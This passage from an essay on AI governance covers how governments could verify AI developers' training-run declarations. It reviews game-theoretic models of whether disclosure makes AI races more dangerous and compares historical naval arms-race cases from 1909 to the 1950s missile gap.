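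Each record could also be revealed in layers. North Korea might first reveal a site's location and type, and then the number of warheads only just before an inspection. Each record would include a random number from outside the country, to prove that North Korea hadn't prepared the record before receiving the number. If the two governments distrusted each other's hash functions, they could combine one chosen by each side, and the result would be secure as long as at least one of the functions was.

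An AI developer could build a similar tree with an entry for each of its clusters in each month. If a rival became suspicious about what one cluster did in March, the developer could open that entry without revealing its other runs. But a warhead declared in March should still be there when inspectors arrive in September, particularly if the country has agreed not to move it, whereas a training run that ended in June leaves nothing in the building to count. Inspectors would need records of the run and some way to tell whether the records were genuine.

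The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests a related method for missiles. A state would show that randomly selected silos were empty, using sealed declarations and satellite images. The method wouldn't work well for AI, because satellites can't show what a data centre's chips are doing.

A company can also prove some facts about a sealed number without opening it, using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine such proofs with commitments to track warheads without intrusive inspections. An AI developer could use one to prove that its sealed compute figure was below 10²⁷ FLOP. Five companies could prove that their sealed figures added up to a published total, so no official would need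 to see the individual figures, although each company could subtract its own figure to learn the sum of the other four. A company that sealed a false figure could still produce valid proofs about it, because the proofs don't check whether the figure is accurate.

### Checking the declaration against the chips

Baker and colleagues propose checking a declared run, without exposing its code, weights or data, on a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that both sides have secured. The inspector supplies the chips so that the developer can't rig them. The developer controls the room and checks everything that leaves it, including radio signals and storage devices, so that the inspector can't steal anything.

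During training, the developer would regularly save snapshots of the model's weights. The inspector would pick a random pair of consecutive snapshots and use the trusted cluster to repeat the training between them with the declared code and data. If the declaration is accurate, the result should closely match the second snapshot. It may not match exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time and get slightly different rounding errors.

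This takes a lot of compute. Suppose the imaginary company saves 1,000 snapshots, one every 2.4 hours. At the same 40% utilisation, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need about two weeks to repeat the training between one snapshot and the next, so it could check seven of these stretches during the 100-day run. If a tenth of the stretches were false, checking seven would give only about an even chance of finding a false one. A cluster of 10,000 chips could check about 69 and would almost certainly find one.

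A developer might try to fool the inspector with data that contains ready-made weights and code that simply copies them into the model. It could also join parts of different runs. One defence is to make the developer start from random weights and process the data in a random order that it didn't choose. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have done only limited testing of such defences. A random order also doesn't work when a model produces its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of training compute.

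Even if the trusted cluster gave only yes-or-no answers, an inspector who could ask enough questions could work out the compute figure. If the figure has 360 possible values, 90 for each of four exponents, the inspector could find it by asking just nine times whether it was above some number. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on which tests to allow and how many. Human inspectors who saw intermediate results might remember them. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work instead, since operators could erase the systems' memories afterwards.

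### Looking for what the developer left out

Repeating parts of a declared run doesn't reveal an undeclared one, so Baker and colleagues propose *compute accounting*, in which the inspector adds up the declared work and compares it with what the chips could have done. Suppose the imaginary company has 200,000 chips at one site. In 100 days they provide 480 million chip-hours, of which the declared run takes 347 million. The other 133 million would be enough for a secret run of about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company would have to show that it used those hours for something else, such as serving customers, and the inspector could repeat a sample of that work too.

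Power meters and other sensors could help estimate how much computation the chips had done, but a chip's utilisation can vary from under 1% to about 90%, and electricity use is only a rough guide to the number of operations. If the inspector's estimate were off by 10% of the site's chip-hours, the company could hide a run of nearly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That may be tolerable if the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, but not if it is 10²⁵ FLOP. A dishonest developer could also exaggerate its declared work, for example by claiming to have done the same calculation twice.

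Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also propose checking a log of the chips' work by repeating some of that work. For sites that a developer claims only serve customers, they suggest a simpler method that requires no access to code, in which inspectors limit how much data passes between small groups of chips (of 128, for example). Each group could still send text to customers, but it couldn't efficiently exchange with other groups the much larger amounts of data needed to train a big model. This would protect secrets well, but the developer would have to let inspectors into the building and give up some flexibility in how it used the chips.

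Employees could also check a declaration. Baker and colleagues describe a supervised computer on which staff could read the parts that concern their own work and privately tell the inspector if anything was wrong. The inspector would take only a hash of the text, to confirm that staff had read the same declaration the company submitted elsewhere. OpenAI listed 287 people as contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, so a false declaration could be hard to hide from everyone who would recognise it. A government could evade this check by dividing the work among a few loyal people who each knew only their own part.

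### What nobody has built yet

Employee interviews could start fairly soon, but most of the technical checks could not. Baker and colleagues say that trusted clusters, tamper-proof server enclosures and reliable tests for forged training records still need work. They also consider it an unsolved problem to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared program by examining the data passing between chips.

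AI chips already have some of the necessary security features. *Confidential Computing* is meant to let a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing the data to either side, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. These features may not withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student used a laptop to break a certified Intel security chip in 2020. If similar flaws turned up in AI chips, fixing them could mean replacing the hardware. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

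Harack, Trager and colleagues say in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, that governments can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They propose fitting data centres with simple monitoring hardware and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where both could run tests without exposing secrets. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread large runs over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

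Five years of serious effort would probably require much more money than the research grants that Baker and colleagues mention, which total $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025. The imaginary company's single run costs about $700 million. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI thought in 2024 that most methods needed years of research, and MIRI's 2026 *Summary* still treats secure chips and trusted computing facilities as research goals.

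### Choosing a method

Governments can combine these methods. On 1 March the imaginary company could give its own government the full declaration and give a rival government only the sealed code. If the rival later received the text and the random number, it could confirm that they matched the code. The company's government could make the same check, so the company would risk discovery if it told the two governments different things.

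| Purpose | Most suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the growth of AI training | Annual totals from several companies, none of them dominant | A total for two countries gives each one the other's figure |
| Show that a run stayed within a limit | A range with the limit at its upper edge | Somebody still has to check that the range is true |
| Help a home government prepare for a new model | Exact figures, given in confidence before the run | A leak reveals everything |
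| Create a public record | Release after 6 to 12 months, or longer for data | Too late to stop the run |
| Prove later what a developer had planned | A sealed declaration with a random number | The declaration may be false |
| Investigate one suspicious site | A sealed declaration that opens one entry at a time | A finished run leaves little to inspect except records |
| Let a rival check a limit during training | Repeating parts of the run in a trusted cluster and accounting for the remaining chip-hours | Needs technology that nobody has yet built or tested well enough |

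## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race more dangerous?

A developer that reads a rival's declaration early enough can change its own plans. Coe and Vaynman model whether a state will open itself to monitoring. The models in this section cover what competing developers do once information has been revealed or hidden. Most of them deal with information about a rival's capability, but one deals with information about whether a rival has stopped, and it leads to quite different conclusions.

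### Close rivals and distant ones

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of *safety*, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

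A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing a little less than s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It will therefore hold back as long as

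(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the second team to overtake it, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

When enmity (e) is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance. When enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80% with the smaller lead and zero with the larger one.

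If each of two teams knows only its own capability and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a capability of 1.5 would choose 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If it then learned that its rival was at 1.4, the risk would rise to 90%, whereas learning that its rival was at 0.7 would lower the risk only to 20%.

A regulator that knew both teams' figures might want to publish them only when the gap was wide. But if it did this regularly, the teams would infer from its silence that the gap was narrow.

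Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk over all the capabilities that teams might have. These range evenly from 0 to a maximum, µ. A high µ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
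| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A race is always safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but a disclosure rule can't create that ignorance. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that teams were in this position, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which methods would work. Developers can now make forecasts from scaling laws, so a declaration moves them from the fourth column of the table to the fifth.

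Letting teams know each other's capabilities usually raises the risk, especially when µ is high. If teams know only their own, the winner takes big risks only when its capability is low, which requires every team's capability to be low. If they know each other's, the winner takes big risks whenever the second team is close behind, which is more common. When µ doubles from 2 to 4 at full enmity, the risk falls to a quarter of its previous level with private information but only to about half with public information.

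The exception is when enmity and µ are both low. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, publication reduces the risk from 56% to 42%. More competitors make publication more dangerous. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 4, the risk is 33% when information is private and 45% when it is public.

### What if the better team can lose?

In this model, moving from slightly behind to slightly ahead turns a certain loss into a certain win. When capabilities are public, a team can see exactly how much safety it must give up to get ahead. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a blog post that draws on joint work with Nuño Sempere, attributes the result to this sudden jump in the odds of winning. Secrecy helps in the model because it makes the change more gradual, and anything else that does so should help too.

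This is a serious objection, because real races probably have no such jump. Developers can't be sure that a slightly better effort will finish first, and a company that finishes second can still sell its product. A state that expects the winner to dominate it might value second place less, but it would still be unsure who would win.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace the jump with a gradual rule. Two states have performances k₁ and k₂, where performance is again capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

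exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

The number m measures *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50% chance. A side with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, and the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

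Decisiveness (m) determines whether a state gains by reducing its safety. Suppose two equally capable states have full enmity and both choose total safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning and succeeding. If one state reduces its safety to 0.9, its chance falls to 47% at m = 1 but rises to 58% at m = 6 and 79% at m = 20. The other state has the same incentives. If both know that they are equal, they end up with a safety level of 2/m whenever m is above 2, which is a third at m = 6 and a tenth at m = 20.

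Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard gains little by taking risks and the leader doesn't need to. States that discover they are close may cut corners drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger except in highly decisive races. In their example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than private information up to a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

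The balance shifts because close rivals who know each other's capabilities end up performing almost equally well. If luck then plays a slightly larger role in the outcome, each has much less to gain by cutting corners, so both become more cautious. When capabilities are private, the eventual winner is usually well ahead, and slightly more luck barely changes its incentives or those of a weak state gambling on a win.

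Even when decisiveness is very high, openness doesn't always make a race much more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which apply when the leader always wins, give a risk of about 49.5% for the illustrated case whether information is private or public. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that when the leader always wins, openness is clearly more dangerous only if the range of capabilities is wide enough.

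They expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where success depends on finding an idea that works, and high when developers are improving a technology they already understand. By that standard, a race to repeat a known method with more compute is more decisive than a race to find a new method. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, though, and it could change during a race.

In a summary for a general audience, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI companies regularly published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to the older model's prediction. This evidence was always imperfect because companies choose what to publish, and it is weaker now that they disclose less about their training. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

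Results from other models differ on whether a wide gap is safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and co-authors in which a wider gap increases the risk between bitter rivals and reduces it between friendlier ones. They also extend their own model to cases where the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by running a dangerous test before it drops out. The risk rises in these cases because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

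### From FLOP to capability

Declarations don't directly include any of the quantities in these models. Armstrong and colleagues define capability as what a team could do before it decides how much safety to give up. The closest item on Belfield's list is declared compute, but it leaves out how efficiently a developer uses that compute. Expected capability, also on the list, is closer to the score, c − s, because a forecast of the finished model reflects any safety the developer plans to give up. A rival therefore couldn't tell from an impressive forecast whether the developer was more capable or just less careful about safety.

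There is also no way to convert FLOP into the model's units. A lead of 0.1 means the second team could catch up by giving up a tenth of total safety. Suppose the imaginary company declares its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a competitor has 4 × 10²⁶. This might be a lead of 0.1 or 0.8. At full enmity, the predicted risk would be 90% for a lead of 0.1 and 20% for a lead of 0.8.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, bring compute into a model directly. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is a power of the compute spent on it:

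p = B · Xᵝ

Here X is the compute used for performance, B is the developer's efficiency and β determines how fast performance grows with compute. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's combined performance. In one of the paper's examples, β is 0.5. If one of two equally efficient developers then uses four times as much compute for performance, it gets twice the performance and has a two-in-three chance of winning. A large lead in declared compute would therefore be useful but would not come close to guaranteeing a win.

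A total FLOP figure doesn't show how much compute a developer devoted to safety. A company that used a fifth of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to make its model safe would declare the same number as one that used none for that purpose. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving firms more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but it can either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. A competitor that read about a huge training run would therefore have reason to expect results sooner, but wouldn't know whether they would be more dangerous.

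The items closest to the safety variable are a company's plans for monitoring the run and the time it gives outside testers. Publishing these wouldn't necessarily calm a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with e = 1, a leader that was 0.1 ahead and publicly committed to a safety level of 0.9 would lose to a rival that chose just under 0.8. The world would be safer than if the leader had chosen 0.1, but the leader would have no reason to commit.

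Whether a declaration is dangerous depends heavily on enmity and decisiveness, which don't appear in declarations. Teams in these models also learn about each other before they choose their safety levels, but a declaration that arrives after training and testing can't affect the safety of that run, though it may affect the next one.

### Knowing that a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of when competitors can stop.

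Two firms advance a technology at the same speed, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's improves. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither has a reason to race past a certain point. Beyond that point, further progress adds less to a firm's profits than it takes away through the risk of disaster, even if its rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop too.

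Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The average delay is 1/ω, where ω is the *detection rate*. If ω is 4 a year, the average delay is three months. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind while the risk of disaster continues, because its rival is still advancing. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is worse than racing. Both firms may then race until disaster strikes, even though each would prefer that both stopped.

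In their numerical example, if the unit of time is a year, disasters occur at a rate of 1 a year while either firm is advancing, so the average wait for one is a year. Each firm gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit if both stop now, 1.18 years if both race forever, and 0.74 years if it stops and its rival never does. Endless racing is possible only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. With a disaster rate of 0.6 a year, the threshold would be seven years, because a less dangerous race is more tempting to continue. Ordinary reporting delays would be far shorter than either threshold, and even if delays were longer than that, endless racing would be only one of the possible outcomes.

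Faster detection also limits how far firms go past the point where they should stop. Each firm would rather stop second, because it gains ground after its rival stops and before it notices. If news takes a month to arrive on average, the advantage of stopping second rather than first is worth a little over half a year's current profit. Every month that both firms keep going costs each of them about that much, so neither would want to hold out for much longer than a month. Shortening the delay reduces the advantage but not the monthly cost, so the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

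### When faster news makes stopping harder

Those results assume that each firm knows its rival is reasonable. Fudenberg and Koh next consider a rival that may never stop, whatever it learns. *Trust* is a firm's belief that its rival isn't of that type.

Two reasonable firms could still agree to both stop on a fixed date without waiting for proof, but each would be tempted to keep going until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. If news is slow, the high risk of disaster during the wait discourages this. Faster news makes waiting less risky, so the agreement can fail.

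For the same numerical example as before, the table shows a firm's expected payoff, in years of current profit, if it thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable. The figures for stopping together and waiting for proof assume that a reasonable rival stops at once, while those for stopping first assume that it stops only when the news arrives.

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
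|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

Better monitoring makes the outcome worse when it shortens the average delay to between about seven and 28 months. With a four-year delay, an agreement to stop together can hold, but it fails once the average delay drops below about 28 months. With a one-year delay, each firm would rather wait for proof than stop first, so both race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay drops below about seven months, and at six months it is slightly better than racing forever.

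Faster detection only partly repairs the damage. With a six-month detection delay, a firm is again willing to stop first, but it still does better by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped than by stopping at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives an upper limit of about 90% on the chance that two reasonable firms never stop at that delay, and even instant detection would only lower the limit to 30%. The true chance could be much lower, but the model doesn't guarantee that.

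In the example, this problem arises only if firms put the chance that their rival is reasonable between about 7% and 12%. Within that range, faster news destroys the agreement before it makes going first worthwhile. Above it, going first becomes worthwhile before the agreement fails, and below it, the agreement was never possible. Different assumptions about profits and disaster would move the range, so the example shows that transparency can backfire, but not that it is likely to.

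### Progress and restraint

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have no progress to reveal, because both advance at the same known speed. Each needs to learn only whether the other has stopped. In a training-run declaration, a company mostly reports that it is going ahead, how much compute it will use, and when it expects to finish. The end date doesn't show that the company is stopping, because it can start another run the next day.

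A report that a company has no large runs under way would be much closer to the signal in the model. The American rule proposed in 2024 would have produced such reports. If a rival could read quarterly reports as soon as they were filed, it would learn of a stop after about six weeks on average. If an agency held each report back for a year, the average would be more than 13 months. Of the distrustful firms in the table, one could stop first with the six-week delay, but both would keep racing with the longer one.

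In the model, news that a firm has stopped is always true. In practice, a company could falsely report that it had nothing to declare, so a rival would also need compute accounting to look for undeclared runs. This makes restraint harder to prove than progress, which a company can show with the records of a single run.

A company's releases are an incomplete guide to its current progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which others see a developer's internal capabilities only after a lag, when it deploys them. A company that has released nothing for six months might have stopped training, or it might be training its most powerful model yet. A complete set of declarations could make it clear sooner which is true.

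Restraint can also mean not abusing a decisive advantage, which no training record would show. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that is developing powerful AI and wants to convince a rival that it wouldn't use such an advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The rival can't learn the state's intentions from a declared compute figure, and a large figure might make it more afraid.

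Real companies can also restart after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh say that their limit on the race no longer applies when companies can do this, although the threat to resume could also persuade rivals to stop earlier. They also consider a danger that remains after everyone stops. How much the race slows then depends on how fast the risk is growing. If the risk is high but no longer growing, firms have little left to protect and keep going. A report that a rival had stopped would be much less reassuring if the danger could outlast the race, since it wouldn't mean that the danger was over.

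### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, both chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round.

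The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or the two players split it if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine would have a 40% chance of a setback.

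Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, added later, seems to have chosen Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

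The clearest pattern came from unplanned analyses. Participants who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. A participant with a 50% chance of switching after a rival's Safe choice would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

The evidence that people take risks because they are behind, the claim in the paper's title, is weaker than the evidence that they copy each other's risks. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% in one version of the analysis, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In a version that left out the participant's first choice, the effect was 27% and not significant (p = 0.113). The estimate was in the opposite direction among people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe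 rival, and in two simpler versions that covered everyone together.

The experiment can't show whether disclosure makes a race more dangerous, because every participant could always see the rival's position, last choice, earnings and accumulated risk. A setback also hurt only the participant who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone. Finally, participants had no way to stop and wait for their rival to stop too.

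Participants reacted to a rival's position in the race and to its choice between Safe and Unsafe, which would come from different parts of a declaration. Position roughly corresponds to expected capability, while the safety choice is closer to a rival's plans for monitoring and testing. To test the two effects directly, researchers would show some pairs only the rival's position, others only its safety choices, and a third group neither.

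## What happened when rivals published or hid their programmes?

Governments in an arms race rarely see a rival's programme as clearly as the players in that experiment saw each other's moves. They work from published plans, intelligence reports and guesses, and in three twentieth-century arms races some of the guesses were badly wrong. In a fourth case, from 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published figures for an AI training run that seem to have been right, but many readers misunderstood them.

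### The 1909 naval scare

Before 1908 Germany in effect declared its battleships in advance, because its public Fleet Laws set out when the navy would order each ship. British planners used this timetable and expected Germany to have at most 13 *dreadnoughts*, the latest type of big-gun warship, by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18.

In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already ordered two battleships that it wasn't due to order until April 1909. The British naval attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story. If ships begun early were also finished early, Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, or even 21. *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (Seligmann, 2010) recounts how the Admiralty then looked for other evidence. In February 1909 it sent Trevor Dawson, a manager at the arms company Vickers, to a shipyard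 in Danzig. The yard wouldn't let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship's keel. Dawson also reported that Krupp, which made the German navy's guns and much of its armour, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of the year, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a whole year.

Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. The public now demanded eight, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and a divided cabinet agreed to build them after months of argument.

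At the end of March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy's building programme, admitted that he had promised two contracts early. He said he had done it to get a better price and still expected the ships in April 1912. The ships weren't early, and in the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts, fewer than even the original British forecast and less than half the highest one.

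The Admiralty had been right about the orders but wrong about how fast Germany could build. Its attachés had toured excellent shipyards and gun factories but knew less about the navy's cumbersome procurement rules and the armour monopoly that kept delivering late. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship. An outsider who counts a company's chips and assumes it uses them well could make the same mistake.

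The British became alarmed when Germany departed from its published timetable. Germany's capacity alone hadn't caused a panic. Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, told Parliament that the Admiralty had known about Krupp's expansion in the winter of 1907–8 but had seen no sign then that Germany meant to build early, according to Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates. After Germany departed from the timetable, the British didn't believe Tirpitz even when he was telling the truth. Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, wrote, "We must have a large margin against lying!"

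Historians disagree about what drove the scare. A. J. A. Morris thinks it rested on assumption and suspicion. Nicholas Lambert has suggested that the Admiralty of those years exploited public fear of Germany to get money. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, on the campaign site Arming All Sides, repeats the more popular view that the blame lies with Herbert Mulliner, an arms manufacturer who warned the government about Krupp and stood to profit from new orders. Seligmann replies that the Admiralty already knew most of what Mulliner told it and distrusted him because of his interest. McKenna had taken the job to keep spending down, but risked his career by demanding eight ships. This is good evidence that the Admiralty believed its own warnings, though weaker evidence that the cabinet would have paid for eight ships without the public clamour.

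### Talks about exchanging figures

According to the historian Woodward, the British government put direct questions to the German ambassador because it was anxious to keep its own naval spending down. From August 1910, a new British attaché, Hugh Watson, suggested a formal exchange of naval information to every senior German officer and official he met (Seligmann, *Pulling Away from the Precipice*, 2024). In April 1911, McKenna announced that the two governments had agreed to the exchange in principle (Evening Post, *Germany and Britain*, 1911).

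Two weeks later an MP asked whether the exchange would take place before or after the government presented its annual naval budget, and the minister couldn't tell him (Hansard (1911)). If each side learned the other's plans before setting its budget, it could cut or increase its own orders in response. Learning them afterwards would let it check for secret orders, but it would have to wait a year to respond. Choosing whether to declare a training run before it starts or after it ends is a similar decision.

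Winston Churchill, who succeeded McKenna, told Parliament in April 1912 that negotiations were still in progress (Hansard, 1912). The talks hadn't produced a working exchange when war broke out in 1914, so nobody knows whether Britain would have believed the German figures.

### The London Naval Treaty of 1936

Britain, the United States and France did agree to exchange building plans, in a treaty they signed in London on 25 March 1936. It limited the size of warships and their guns, for example to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns for a battleship, but not the number of ships. The official text, in the New Zealand General Assembly's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), sets out what each government had to tell the others:

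| When | What |
|---|---|
| First four months of each year | Number of ships planned in each category, and the largest gun on each |
| At least four months before work starts on a ship | Displacement, dimensions, engines, speed, fuel, guns, torpedo tubes and aircraft |
| As soon as possible after work starts | Date of laying the keel |
| Within a month of completion | Completion date and final details |

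A government couldn't lay a ship's keel until four months after the other governments had received both its annual programme and the ship's details. If it made an important change to the design before starting, it had to report the change and wait another four months. The treaty counted a month as 30 days, so each wait was 120 days. That was tolerable for a battleship that took three years to build, but the imaginary company's training run takes only 100 days, so the same rule would more than double the time between declaring the run and finishing it.

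Governments had to keep what they received confidential until the country that supplied it chose to publish. The treaty didn't set a penalty for leaks or provide for inspections. The list of details left out armour, so a rival would learn a ship's size and guns but not how much damage it could withstand.

One clause addressed the danger that declarations would speed up a race. A government could depart from its declared programme if a change of circumstances threatened its security, but construction by other members within the limits didn't count as such a change. A government alarmed by a rival's programme could order more ships the next year, but it couldn't revise the current year's plan for that reason alone. Few proposals for AI declarations contain anything similar.

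There were no inspections, so the exchange depended on honesty. Germany accepted similar rules in a separate agreement with Britain in 1937. It declared that its battleship Bismarck would displace 35,000 tons, but the finished ship displaced almost 42,000.

### Japan's silence

Japan had walked out of the London conference and didn't sign the treaty. Its navy minister said in December 1936 that publishing future plans would weaken the country's defence and drag it into naval competition, as the American ambassador reported to Washington (Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). A Japanese spokesman later gave another reason, that countries with smaller resources needed more secrecy because they relied more on special classes of warship (Evening Star (1938)).

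Japan's absence soon weakened the limits. The treaty's 14-inch gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the 1922 naval treaty failed to accept it by April 1937, and Japan refused. Foreign attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might be planning ships of 50,000 tons. The British ambassador told Grew privately that Japan was testing 18-inch guns.

On 5 February 1938 Britain, the United States and France asked Japan for information and an assurance that it would respect the limits. The British note, quoted in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), gave Japan until 20 February. Without a satisfactory answer, Britain would "be compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorised ships beyond the limits. Japan refused a week after the request (Hansard, 1938).

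The three governments still had little evidence. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, told the American embassy in London that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of an oversized Japanese ship, but that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security (Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). France couldn't confirm the rumours either, and warned its partners about the consequences of a first departure from the treaty, according to a telegram published by the US State Department. By 1 April the United States and Britain had invoked the treaty's escape clause anyway. Two months later the British government planned to ask Parliament for two battleships above the old limit, with 16-inch guns (*Britain's Reply*).

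Japan had started building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937, so an honest answer in February would have alarmed the other powers even more than a refusal. The Spectator's *Japan and Bigger Battleships* had predicted that Japan's silence would lead Britain and America to build larger ships, and that Japan would then have to do the same, whether or not it had seriously intended to. This is a plausible account of how secrecy feeds a race, but it doesn't fit Japan, which was already building a larger ship.

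The Yamato also shows a limit to Coe and Vaynman's argument that battleship limits worked between the wars because governments could check them by spying. Four months after work on the ship began, Hull still couldn't establish that Japan was building anything over the limit. It was easier for spies and attachés to see that a navy was building battleships than to measure the ships. Outsiders have a similar problem with data centres and the training runs inside them.

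The treaty's members, meanwhile, kept consulting one another. But Britain, France and the United States didn't expect to fight each other, so their willingness to exchange plans is weak evidence about whether declarations can reassure enemies.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced in August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites. American intelligence agencies responded by estimating that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might even be a crash effort. CIA (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to this estimate and says that a major gap in information was central to the dispute.

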